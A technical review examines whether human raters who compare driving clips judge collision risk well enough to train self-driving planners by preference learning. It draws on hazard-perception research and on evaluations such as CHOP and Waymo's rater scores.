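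As a vehicle approaches, its image grows, and the image's size divided by its rate of growth equals the time to collision. The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers use this ratio to control braking. The table applies the ratio to a video 1,280 pixels wide that covers a 60-degree view, with a car 1.8 metres wide and a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide.

| What approaches | Time to collision | Width in the picture | Growth per second |
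|---|---|---|---|
| Car 30 m away, closing at 10 m/s | 3 s | 67 pixels | 22 pixels |
| Motorcycle 30 m away, closing at 10 m/s | 3 s | 30 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Car 90 m away, closing at 30 m/s | 3 s | 22 pixels | 7 pixels |

A viewer who perceived the ratio would judge all three situations equally urgent, but one who went by growth alone would judge the nearer car about three times as urgent as the distant one and would underrate the motorcycle, whose rider has the least protection. The distant car is closing three times as fast as the nearer one and would hit with nine times the energy.

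Laboratory experiments have mostly found that people shown an approaching object on film underestimate the time left before it arrives, and by more when the true time is longer. This error is cautious, and it need not spoil a comparison. If everyone perceived 60% of the true time, 2 seconds would look like 1.2 and 4 seconds like 2.4, so the order would stay the same. Comparisons go wrong when the error differs between the two clips, as it would if one showed a motorcycle and the other a lorry. Different gaps could also make the error differ, since gaps affected perceived speed in the racing videos mentioned earlier.

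A small screen makes other cars look farther away. If the same video fills a phone screen 14 centimetres wide, held 35 centimetres from the eyes, everything in it looks about 2.9 times smaller than it would from the driver's seat. A viewer who judges distance by the usual size of a car would place one that is 30 metres away at about 87 metres. The cue for time to collision is unchanged, because it depends on the ratio of a car's size in the image to how fast it grows, but distance was the cue that affected He and colleagues' ratings most. Both clips in a pair shrink equally, which preserves their order, but the danger in both may look too mild to outweigh a few seconds saved.

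### Viewers from different countries

The roads viewers are used to affect what looks dangerous to them. Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues (2020), in *Risk perception*, showed 800 people dashcam videos from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe and asked them to press a key whenever the situation felt risky. The researchers considered that people might recognise hazards more readily in their own region, or might have become used to them.

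Participants from India perceived little risk in hazards that alarmed other participants, such as a stationary car on a highway. Participants from Venezuela were better than the rest at detecting inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan city.

Viewers who are used to a hazard may be right to see less risk in it. Where stopped cars are common, drivers may expect them and steer round them, so each one may cause fewer crashes than it would elsewhere. We would need crash records for that kind of hazard in each country to tell whether the viewers from India were complacent or well informed. The groups were also small, with 52 people from India, 75 from Venezuela, 79 from the United States and 32 from Western Europe (the other 562 came from elsewhere). With 32 people, an observed share of 50% is compatible with a true share between about 33% and 67%.

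When a company recruits raters online, its choice of where to recruit therefore affects the reward function. *The Reasonable Crowd* required raters to have driven in North America, which suits a planner meant for roads there. The same raters might overlook the roadworks in Venezuela. Local raters would be more likely to notice them, but might accept a planner that passes a stopped car with less room than a newcomer would want.

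## Hidden and rare hazards

A viewer comparing clips has to imagine a danger that the clip may never show in order to prefer a car that slows beside a parked van. Psychologists have studied a related skill for decades, mostly to test drivers, by asking people to spot hazards in traffic films as early as they can.

### What a hazard-perception test measures

In a hazard-perception test, people watch traffic filmed from the driver's seat and respond as soon as they notice a danger developing. Mieran, Hill and colleagues (2025) used an Australian version with 30 clips in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers’ hazard perception*. In each clip, a driver would have to slow down or change course to avoid a crash. Viewers click on the road user involved, and the score is their average response time.

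Researchers usually count a response only if it falls within a hazard window. In a test of taxi drivers, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*) opened the window when the hazard began to emerge and closed it when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision. A traffic police officer and a safety expert set the windows separately, and their agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. In a similar test by Sun and Hua (2019, *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response*), the windows lasted between 2 and 4.5 seconds.

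Suppose a pedestrian steps out 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes are on, which leaves the driver 2.2 seconds to react. At 30 kilometres an hour, the driver would have 4.8 seconds. Driving more slowly more than doubles the time to react, but the test scores the viewer's reaction and ignores the filmed driver's choice of speed.

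Mieran and colleagues took half of their clips from an earlier test whose scores predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving. Scores on similar tests distinguish novices from experienced drivers and, where researchers have checked, predict the viewers' own crash involvement. But someone who spots danger early may well drive more safely and still be poor at judging which of two filmed cars is more likely to crash.

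A late click is also hard to interpret, because the viewer may have noticed the danger late, or noticed it early and thought it too minor to click on. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) avoided this problem by cutting each clip to black just as the hazard began and asking what the hazard was, where it was, and what would happen next. Experienced drivers averaged 4.65 points out of 6 and novices 3.44, although much of this difference disappeared after adjusting for age. People with lower scores had committed more traffic violations in the past year, but scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in violations (correlation −0.28).

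Wu and colleagues also cite research in which repeat traffic offenders detected hazards well but underestimated the risk and drove less cautiously than other people. A rater could likewise notice the parked van and still prefer the car that drives quickly past it.

### When something blocks the view

Sun and Hua compared overt hazards, which stay visible as they develop, with covert hazards, which are partly or completely hidden at the start. In one covert clip, a pedestrian walks out in front of a stopped bus. In another, trees hide a car joining from a side road. The test had 26 clips, with 12 for each type of hazard and two for practice.

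The participants were 40 novice drivers, averaging nine months' experience, and 35 experienced drivers, averaging nearly 13 years. They clicked when they detected a hazard, then watched each clip again and rated its risk from 1 to 5. The table gives the direction of each difference and its effect size (partial eta squared, from 0 to 1).

| Measure | Covert compared with overt hazards | Experienced compared with novice drivers |
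|---|---|---|
| Hazards responded to | Fewer (0.068) | More (0.169) |
| Response time | Slower (0.440) | Faster (0.316) |
| Risk rating | Higher (0.087) | Higher (0.227) |

Part of the difference in response time comes from how Sun and Hua scored missed hazards. For each miss, they entered the average time of the drivers who did respond, plus three standard deviations. Drivers missed covert hazards more often, so this rule lengthened the covert times more.

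Sun and Hua expected people to rate covert hazards as less risky, but people rated them as riskier. Everyone had already watched the pedestrian come out from behind the bus, so the ratings do not show that people fear hazards they cannot see. A person comparing two driving clips usually sees the bus but not a pedestrian.

The taxi-driver study used an eye tracker to separate looking from responding. Its 60 drivers saw 12 clips with covert hazards and 12 with overt ones. They took longer to look at the covert hazards, and then longer to click. Half of the drivers had been awake for at least 24 hours. These drivers responded more slowly than the rested drivers to covert hazards but faster to overt ones.

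The tired drivers' faster responses are less reassuring than they seem, because Sun, Zhang and colleagues timed them from when a driver first looked at the hazard. These drivers looked later, when the danger may already have been more obvious. The result suggests that fatigue might affect clip labellers most when they judge hidden hazards.

Spotting a hazard on film is easier than avoiding it while driving. In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), 35 people drove through six hazardous scenes in a simulator. A car, a cyclist and a pedestrian each caused one overt and one covert hazard. When drivers braked, the median time to collision was 3.52 seconds in the overt scenes and 2.90 seconds in the covert ones.

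Wei and colleagues report collisions in 1.9% of cases with overt hazards and 18.1% with covert ones, which would be 2 and 19 out of 105. They appear to have counted any case with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a crash, so there may have been fewer real collisions. They used only one scene of each kind, and the scenes differed in more than visibility. In the covert car scene, for example, the other car drove out from behind a fence around roadworks, while in the overt one it signalled for three seconds and changed lanes.

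Drivers did not approach covert hazards more slowly than overt ones. They averaged 45.9 km/h in the covert scenes and 44.3 km/h in the overt ones. But when they could see the other car signalling, many had already slowed down. Those who never braked for it were travelling at about 46 km/h, compared with 59 km/h for those who did. Raters who drive like these participants might find it odd when a planner slows down for a hazard it cannot see.

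### Whether experience or training helps

In Sun and Hua's test, experienced drivers did better than novices with both overt and covert (out-of-sight) hazards. Their advantage in response time was slightly larger for overt hazards (0.326) than for covert ones (0.216), so experience did not especially improve reactions to covert hazards. Experienced drivers who rated the covert hazards as riskier also responded to them faster (a correlation of −0.36), but novices showed no such link.

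Sun, Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which experience mattered more for hidden danger. Learner drivers in one study spotted as many hazards as experienced drivers and instructors when another road user's behaviour revealed the danger. But they missed more of the hazards that a driver has to infer from the surroundings, as a rater must do with a parked van.

There is less evidence on training. Sun and Hua describe an earlier experiment in which untrained novices responded more slowly than trained ones because they were more reluctant to call a situation hazardous, not because they were worse at detecting hazards. Training could still help raters, since someone who needs less evidence to call a scene dangerous is probably more willing to approve of a cautious car. None of these studies tested whether training changes which of two clips a person prefers.

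Researchers cannot identify people who are good at spotting hazards by asking them how good they are. In the study by Mieran and colleagues, the 41 participants rated their own performance after the test, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with their scores. In Sun and Hua's test, people's confidence in their risk ratings was almost unrelated to how many hazards they had responded to (−0.08 for overt and −0.05 for covert hazards). Dandekar and colleagues kept only the most confident answers in their study of driving clips, but this filter may have done little to select people who notice danger. A hazard-perception test would be a better way to screen raters, and Sun and Hua's session took only about 25 minutes.

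### How brief a look is enough

People can quickly detect a hazard that is in view. In MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, 49 participants watched road videos. Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed to see 220 milliseconds of video to detect a hazard and 388 milliseconds to choose how to avoid it, and older drivers needed longer. In *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye*, Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues (2017) found that people begin to understand a road scene after about 100 milliseconds and understand it better with more video.

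A clip of several seconds is therefore long enough to notice most visible hazards. But Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that people who see a scene briefly can miss pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, especially in crowded traffic. Raters of driving clips usually have more time, though they also have to follow the automated car and compare two videos.

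Drivers can predict some hazards shortly before they begin. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, drivers watched excerpts of road videos and clicked where they expected a hazard to appear. Their clicks moved closer together as the hazard approached, with most of the change between 2 seconds and half a second before it began. Click locations also correlated moderately (0.52) with where another 30 drivers had looked in the same videos. Stopping a clip five seconds before a pedestrian steps out may therefore remove most of the cues that people use.

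### How often people miss rare hazards

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether people overlook hazards when hazards are rare. They showed dashcam clips lasting a third of a second, and the hazardous ones ended just before the driver reacted. After each clip, viewers said whether it contained something that would need a response on the road. In one session, 220 of 440 clips contained a hazard. In another session, on a different day, the same people saw hazards in 20 of 500 clips.

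The table shows the share of hazards that viewers missed. Each pair of rows comes from a different group of people, with 16 people in the first two groups and 32 in the last.

| Clips with a hazard | Told "correct" or "incorrect" after each clip | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 18.2% |
| 4% | Yes | 39.7% |
| 50% | No | 23.6% |
| 4% | No | 26.6% |
| 10% | Yes | 36.6% |
| 1% | Yes | 56.9% |

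Viewers also raised fewer false alarms when hazards were rare (1.4% of harmless clips instead of 8.6%). Kosovicheva and colleagues found that people's ability to tell hazardous clips from harmless ones did not change significantly in the first group. Instead, people needed stronger evidence before they reported a hazard.

Feedback explains why they would do this. Someone who watched the 500 clips with the habits they had when hazards were common would miss about 4 of the 20 hazards and raise about 41 false alarms, so they would see "incorrect" about 45 times. With the habits people adopted, they would miss about 8 hazards but raise only about 7 false alarms, for a total of about 15 errors. A person who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore learn to miss more hazards. This is reasonable if all errors matter equally, but overlooking a pedestrian is much worse than being wary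 of an empty crossing.

In the last group, half of the participants read that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for the rare hazards, but their results did not differ significantly from those of the others. In another group, people could correct each answer before moving on. They still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones, so accidental responses did not explain all the misses.

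Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, asked whether people miss even the worst hazards more often when they are rare. They combined the same data with ratings by 48 other drivers, who had scored each clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). Viewers missed the most dangerous hazards less often overall, but when they received feedback, rarity raised their miss rate by 12 percentage points in the most dangerous quarter of clips.

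Song and Wolfe also calculated how hazardous a clip had to be for viewers to report a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold was 0.30 higher with feedback and 0.13 higher without it. The increase without feedback was statistically significant, although the original analysis had found no significant effect. So removing feedback reduces the effect of rarity but probably does not eliminate it.

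People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people who heard a warning sound at the start of a hazard took 0.28 seconds on average to respond in an experiment where every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds in a separate experiment where half did. In the first experiment, people could have responded to the sound without checking the road, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast they saw the hazard.

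### Why uneventful clips invite the same error

Clips taken from ordinary traffic contain very few hazards, for the reasons given in the section on theory. After judging hundreds of uneventful pairs, raters may need a stronger sign of danger to outweigh a few seconds saved. They would then choose the quicker clip in the few pairs where the choice matters most.

Suppose 1% of pairs contain a hazard that makes the quicker drive dangerous. If raters miss 57% of these hazards, as viewers did when 1% of clips were hazardous, and choose the quicker drive whenever they miss one, then 57% of the votes on those pairs will favour the dangerous drive. A majority of 25 independent raters would choose it in about three-quarters of those pairs. Raters should miss fewer hazards than this, because they can watch a driving clip for several seconds and often replay it, whereas those viewers saw only a third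 of a second.

Raters who compare clips usually don't hear whether they were right, much like participants in the condition where rarity had a small effect. But the clip can act as feedback. When a car slows beside a van and nobody appears, the viewer learns that the car didn't need to slow. Kosovicheva and colleagues think that drivers give themselves this kind of feedback after braking for nothing, and that it may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. A company that checks raters against the majority answer would add more feedback, and if most raters missed a hazard, the check would count against a rater who noticed it.

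Because people can still recognise the hazards, researchers can reduce the problem by changing the mix of clips. They could put a hazard in half of the pairs raters see, then give those pairs less weight in training to match how often such hazards occur. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* already concentrates on rare and difficult scenes. However, raters who expect a hazard every time may see danger where there is none, just as viewers raised more false alarms when half of the clips were hazardous.

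### When people know the odds

Some errors remain even when people don't have to notice a hazard. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they sped up and the light turned red, but if they stopped, they would be late and pay a different fine.

Kwon and colleagues set the chance of a red light at either 95% or 5%. They sometimes stated this chance, sometimes gave it as a count, such as 19 of the previous 380 cars, and sometimes left it out. Given the fines, stopping was the better choice at 95% and speeding up was better at 5%. In every condition, most people stopped. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so they weren't answering carelessly.

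Kwon and colleagues explain the caution with a model from behavioural economics, called cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort both the size of a loss and its probability. For losses, the model replaces the true probability p with

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

When δ is 1, probabilities are unchanged. When it is below 1, small probabilities seem larger and large ones seem smaller. As an illustration, if δ is 0.7, a driver treats a 5% chance as about 11%. The expected cost of speeding up then seems to be about $54 instead of $25, so the driver would stop to avoid the ticket even if the fine for being late were $50.

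By the same formula, a merge that crashes once in 10,000 times would feel like one that crashes about once in 630, and a merge that crashes once in a million times would feel like one that crashes about once in 16,000. Both would seem more dangerous than they are, and the first would seem only 25 times as dangerous as the second, when it is really 100 times as dangerous.

However, the yellow-light answers can't show that people misjudged the 5%. Some may have chosen to stop because running a red light is illegal or because they pictured a crash, and the fines don't account for either reason. Participants also only stated what they would do. They didn't drive or watch clips of the two choices.

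In another experiment by Kwon and colleagues, people did learn the odds from videos. They could help a robot build a stable cup tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that fell 80% of the time. The videos showed five successful attempts at the stable tower and five attempts at the unstable one, four of which failed. Most people chose the stable tower, although the unstable one was worth slightly more on average, at 21 points. This suggests that people can take account of a risk they see in clips when failures are common, but crashes are usually too rare to show up in five clips.

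People sometimes give small risks too little weight. Yechiam and colleagues (2016), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, cite field studies suggesting that summaries of how common a risk is can lead people to take more risks. As the title indicates, people who repeatedly saw such summaries gave rare events too little weight. Telling raters the crash rate of each driving style may therefore have a different effect on the first pair of clips they judge than on the five-hundredth.

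Either distortion causes the same trouble for a program that learns from comparisons. Kwon and colleagues point out that the usual model of human choice, which is also the standard preference model, cannot predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward; at most it can predict an even split. A program that doesn't know the true reward will therefore adjust its estimate of the reward until the popular choice looks best, which is the confusion Tung and colleagues found with simulated raters.

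### Credit for slowing when nobody appears

Hazard-perception tests show that many people can recognise a danger once it begins to develop. But a rater who compares two clips of a car passing a van has to approve of the car that slowed down in case a child stepped out, even though no child appeared.

The tests give no credit for that kind of foresight. Every scored clip in Sun and Hua's test contained a hazard, so participants never had to judge a stopped bus when no pedestrian came out. In the taxi-driver study, clicks before the window opened were invalid, so a driver who clicked on seeing the bus, two seconds before the pedestrian emerged, scored nothing for that click. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether drivers looked at the spot where the hidden person would first appear, but did not count looks at the vehicle hiding that person.

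Another test used by Mieran and colleagues comes closer to the rater's task. People watch 16 clips filmed from a moving car, with no vehicle or obstacle ahead to slow it down, and say how much faster or slower they would drive. Their answers reliably indicate how much they speed in real life. So when nothing is in the way, people's opinion of a filmed car's speed depends partly on their own habits. If two clips differ only in how fast a car passes a van, raters' votes may mainly reflect how fast they like to drive.

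The same study suggests that caution can change even when the ability to spot hazards does not. Medicinal cannabis users took the tests once without the drug and once after their prescribed dose. After the dose, they chose slower speeds and longer following distances, but their hazard-perception scores did not decline significantly. They knew when they had taken the drug, so they may have been compensating for an effect they expected.

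None of the studies described here asked raters to compare a car that slows for a possible hidden hazard with one that does not, and then checked their choices against the risk. The closest existing practice is Waymo's scoring guide, which deducts one point for unnecessary braking. *WOD-E2E* treats 6 out of 10 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so a car that loses that point for slowing beside a van still passes, but ranks below an otherwise identical car that did not slow.

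Researchers could test this with four simulated clips of a car driving down the same street at 30 or 50 kilometres an hour, with or without a parked van. Nobody would step out in any clip. One group of raters would compare the two speeds in the clips with the van, and another group would compare them in the clips without it.

If raters think about who might be behind the van, more of them should choose the slower car when the van is there. With one answer per person, about 93 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50%. If both groups chose the slower car equally often, the raters would be ignoring the van, even if they would quickly click on a child who ran out from behind it.

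## Collision rates of planners trained on human comparisons

Researchers can train a planner on raters' choices and count its collisions before and after, without settling what the raters perceive. This count does not depend on the raters' opinions, whereas the early simulator studies mostly asked people whether they liked the result. The clearest counts come from a walking robot rather than a car.

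### A robot among pedestrians

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, used recordings of robots that people had steered among pedestrians. For each scene, they drew four paths that the robot could take next. One was the recorded path, and two were copies of it, one turned left and one turned right. For the fourth, an annotator said whether the robot should keep further left, further right or neither, and a program drew a longer or shorter path to match.

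Annotators then saw two of the paths on the same camera image and picked the safer or more appropriate one, considering clearance, collision risk, people nearby and progress towards the goal. There were eight annotators, two for each scene. Four paths make six pairs, so the 187,920 scenes gave 1,127,520 comparisons. That is an average of at least 140,940 per person, or about 196 hours at five seconds each.

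Annotators could also answer "both bad" or "no preference", and the researchers dropped those pairs from training. The published total is exactly six pairs per scene, so it seems to include the dropped ones.

Annotators agreed 79.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.72. That kappa fits a choice among four equally popular options, which could be the four answers or the four paths. With two equally popular options, it would be only 0.59.

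The researchers used the choices to train the robot in two ways. One method trained it to copy the path that won the most comparisons in each scene. The other fitted a reward function to the choices with the standard preference model, then trained the robot to increase that reward without straying far from its earlier behaviour. On new scenes, the reward function gave the path people preferred a higher score in 83% of comparisons. Neither method had a separate collision term, so the new information about safety came from the labels.

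Seneviratne and colleagues applied both methods to three existing navigation programs and compared the results with the same programs trained to copy the recorded paths. In tests on recordings, they counted a planned path as a near-collision if it came closer to an obstacle than the robot's width. A laser scanner measured the distance, and neither the navigation programs nor the reward function used its readings. In live tests, a four-legged robot made five runs in each of three indoor settings, and they counted physical contacts and safety interventions. The robot had no other system for avoiding obstacles.

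| Program and test | Copying recorded paths | Copying preferred paths | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM, near-collisions on recordings | 5,529 | 2,219 | 2,156 |
| ViNT, near-collisions on recordings | 5,192 | 3,848 | 3,497 |
| OmniVLA, near-collisions on recordings | 2,453 | 897 | 845 |
| GNM, events in 15 live runs | 18 | 8 | 7.5 |
| ViNT, events in 15 live runs | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| OmniVLA, events in 15 live runs | 11 | 1 | 2 |

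The live counts come from multiplying the published averages by the number of runs. Seneviratne and colleagues report that copying preferred paths reduced events by 46.4% and that the learned reward reduced them by 80.1%. Those figures are averages of the three programs' percentage changes, so they don't show the slight rise in events for ViNT.

The live results contain some errors. The half event in the table comes from a published average of 1.10 events over five runs, which is impossible with whole-number counts. In another setting, the robot reached its goal in 40% of runs but reportedly completed only 20% of the route on average. These errors are small compared with the overall fall from 43 events to about 10.

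A robot can also avoid collisions by standing still. After training on the learned reward, ViNT had no events but reached its goal in only 4 of 15 runs. That was up from 2 before the training, and it also completed more of the route on average, so it was not simply standing still.

Some of the benefit may come from people giving directions rather than comparing paths. An annotator's instruction to go left or right shaped one of the four paths, and the copying method used that path when it tied for the most wins. Training on a program's ranking of the same four paths by clearance, as measured by the scanner, would show whether human choices add anything to those measurements.

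### What carries over to cars

The robot results are good evidence that people can recognise when a path leaves too little room around visible obstacles, and that a planner can learn to do the same from their choices. Driving requires the same ability, for example when passing a parked van or a cyclist.

Speed matters much more for a car than for a slow robot. A robot moving at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, with half a second to react and gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, stops in about 1.3 metres. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 28 metres, even with harder braking. A path drawn on a still image shows clearly where a vehicle will go but gives only a rough idea of how fast. An annotator who chooses well between paths for the robot could therefore still miss much of what makes a car dangerous.

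The robot also failed often enough for its failures to be counted, with 43 events in 45 runs before training on preferences. At two crashes per million miles, the illustrative rate used earlier, a car would need to drive about 21 million miles to have 43 crashes. The robot's main fault was going too close to things in plain view, and a car planner that has already learned to avoid visible obstacles has less to gain from preference labels.

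### Training a car to drive aggressively

Li and colleagues tuned a car planner towards an aggressive style, but did not use comparisons as training labels. They found suitable scenes among occasions when human drivers had taken over from an automated system. These takeovers were sorted into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They then used rules to pick the moment of the decisive action, and inspectors checked a random sample.

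The reward for staying close to the recorded drive combined the average distance between the planned and recorded paths with the distance between them at the end. It had no collision term. A second part of the training objective kept the planner close to its earlier behaviour, so any caution it retained came mostly from earlier training.

People compared paths only in the evaluation. Five annotators judged that the tuned planner matched the requested style as well as or better than the untuned one in 75% of cases. The researchers had picked 199 scenes in which the untuned planner missed the style.

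In one example, the untuned planner stays behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The tuned planner passes them by crossing into the opposite lane, where there is another vehicle. In another example, the tuned planner passes a vulnerable road user at a much higher speed. Both changes could easily raise collision risk.

Li and colleagues report high safety scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives, including 99.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. But they obtained those scores without the company data used to teach the aggressive style, and by choosing the best of 100 candidate paths. The scores therefore come from a different version of the planner, and the effect of the tuning on collisions remains unknown.

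### Crashes that look unrealistic

An older study did find fewer collisions in simulated traffic after training on human choices. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) generated five possible continuations of each of 500 recorded scenes. Annotators picked the most realistic one or said that none was realistic, in which case the recorded traffic counted as the winner.

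Real drivers rarely crash or leave the road during a ten-second clip, so simulations that show them doing so look unrealistic. Judgements of realism can therefore teach a program to avoid visible crashes, even though nobody asked these annotators about safety.

Cao and colleagues fitted a reward function to people's choices and added it to the simulator's original training objective. They measured the average share of vehicles in a scene that collided or left the road. The simulator could also follow a hand-written instruction while generating traffic, and the size of the improvement depended heavily on the instruction.

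| Instruction to the simulator | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 27.1% | 5.4% |
| Stay on the road | 45.5% | 21.4% |
| Keep to a target speed | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| Reach a given point | 38.7% | 34.1% |

The largest proportional fall in collision rate, about 80% (from 27.1% to 5.4%), came when a rule against collisions was in force both before and after training. The labels and the rule seem to have worked together, so this fall does not measure the effect of the labels alone. With instructions about speed or destination, the learned reward made little difference, and Cao and colleagues suggest that such instructions may overpower it.

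The same reward function also reduced failures in two other traffic simulators, from 31.4% to 23% and from 39% to 22%. This suggests that what it learned from the annotators' choices was not specific to one simulator. Still, a 5.4% failure rate means that about one vehicle in 19 failed within ten seconds. The training therefore removed crude errors from a program that made many of them, which is only weak evidence about the subtler errors of a good planner.

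More recent papers also use the word "preference", sometimes without human raters. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives its preferences from a program that scores the planner's candidate paths, so good driving from that planner could not show that people judge risk well. *The Ethical Decision Head* uses human choices, but its annotators judge ethics, which may include how a car distributes danger as well as how much it creates.

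### How Waymo made its rater scores

Waymo's researchers built *WOD-E2E* around situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and an AI model marked 6,888 miles as unusual, and people then kept about 30% of those miles. The dataset has 4,021 segments with events such as construction, falling objects, and pedestrians behaving unexpectedly.

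For each segment, labellers chose the earliest moment at which the critical event was visible and the car had begun to respond. A trained model proposed up to 64 paths, and a program reduced them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters picked three of these paths, at least one of which had to be good driving, and scored each from 0 to 10.

The raters had far more information than someone watching a short clip. They could move through the scene in time, see boxes around other road users, and check how each path would interact with what those road users did next in the recording. This helps with visible conflicts, but it also shows raters what happened afterward. A fast pass beside a van shows no conflict if nobody stepped out in the recording. The recorded road users also reacted to the real car, so they might have moved differently if it had taken another path.

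Waymo's scoring guide deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking. Taken literally, it gives a path whose only fault is a collision a score of 8. A safe path with unnecessary braking and a hesitation also scores 8, and a safe path can score as low as 6. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, and they probably do so for a crash, but the extra amount is at their discretion.

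A new planner does not receive its own ratings. The Rater Feedback Score compares its path with the three rated ones after 3 and 5 seconds. For each rated path,

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0).

Here, the sideways distance between the paths and the distance along the road are each divided by their own limit, and d is the larger result. When the rated car starts at about 40 km/h or more, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. The planner gets the best of the three scores, averaged over the two times, and never less than 4.

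Suppose a path rated 10 passes a cyclist with 0.9 metres to spare after 3 seconds. A planner whose path runs 1 metre closer would hit the cyclist and could still score 10. A wrong turn and a fatal crash would both get the minimum score of 4 if they are far from every rated path.

Waymo's researchers checked the score by testing planners they expected to be better in rare situations. The score rose from 7.14 for the basic version to 7.22 after training on unusual scenes, 7.30 with more cameras, and 7.39 when the planner could generate several answers. These increases match the researchers' expectations, but this check does not test whether the score predicts collisions. The researchers also inspected individual examples, but they do not report how often raters agreed.

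One planner, Poutine, learned directly from this score. It reached 7.99 on Waymo's leaderboard, compared with 7.56 for AutoVLA, whose reward measured distance from the recorded drive. *WOD-E2E* attributes much of the difference to the choice of reward. But the leaderboard uses the same score that Poutine was trained to raise, and the two planners used different training data. The comparison doesn't include collision rates, so we cannot tell whether the ratings made Poutine safer.

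### An outside check of the scores

Sun and colleagues drew planners' paths on camera images and checked the rater scores on 151 of Waymo's scenes. They counted a threat when the planner's path had any of 32 listed kinds of danger or fault that the human driver's path did not have.

Of the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% added a collision threat. VMA, the researchers' own planner, led Waymo's benchmark with a score of 8.06, but it added a collision threat in 16% of scenes, compared with 9% for a rival planner, RAP.

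Some high scores came from the raters' judgement. In one scene, the human driver gave way to a cyclist, but a path that did not had a rating of 10, and a planner that followed it also scored 10. In another, the human driver waited at a junction, but the top-rated path led slowly into it. Other high scores came from the scoring formula. One planner headed for the edge of the road in a turn and still scored 10 because it was close enough to the rated path. More careful raters could prevent the errors in the first two scenes, but not the one in the turn.

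The 40% is not a collision rate, because the threats include inefficient driving and pointless drifting, and people judged each threat without running the scene to see whether a crash followed. Sun and colleagues also removed scenes with obvious uncertainty about the future, which probably excluded many hidden hazards.

They also found added threats in 65% of Poutine's paths, but they had rebuilt Poutine because its makers had not released the code. Their copy matched the performance of a basic version, which may not have learned from rater scores, so the 65% figure does not show the effect of such training.

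Sun and colleagues also argue that rater scores are unstable, but these scores are about as stable as threat counts when each measure selects about half the scenes. For Poutine and RAP, the worst tenth of scenes by rater score overlapped by only 25%, but the worst half overlapped by 70%. By comparison, Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes in which RAP did. Judging from the published overlaps, this analysis counted threats in 80 of Poutine's 151 scenes (53%, compared with 65% in the final results). A random set of 80 scenes would include about 53% of those in which RAP added a threat.

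### Asking raters for a reason

To test a labelling procedure properly, researchers would train the same planner on labels collected with and without it, then count collisions. Of the procedures considered here, asking people for the reasons behind their choices has come closest to being tested this way. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people compared paths around obstacles in an off-road simulator and marked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", giving a dataset of 350 comparisons.

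The researchers trained reward functions with and without the reasons. They also tried regularisation, which discourages very large rewards and sudden changes in them. They added each learned reward, multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a task reward that already penalised collisions and closeness to obstacles. Success meant reaching the goal in time without a collision. Separately, three annotators compared matched paths without knowing which method had produced them.

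| What the learned reward used | Success at weight 0.1 | Success at weight 0.2 | Annotators' preference at 0.1 | Annotators' preference at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

In a similar test, the task reward alone gave a success rate of 67.5%, so human choices without reasons or regularisation produced no measurable improvement. Adding reasons raised success slightly at both weights. The published averages and spreads are consistent with two runs of 30 drives for each method. If that is the design, reasons added 4 successes in 60 drives at the lower weight and 2 at the higher one.

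When regularisation was already in use, adding reasons gained about 2 successes at the lower weight and lost about 5 at the higher one. Average clearance from obstacles rose in all four comparisons with and without reasons, from 1.78 to 2.01 in the largest case. Reasons had a much clearer effect on annotators' preference, which about doubled or tripled when reasons were added to choices alone.

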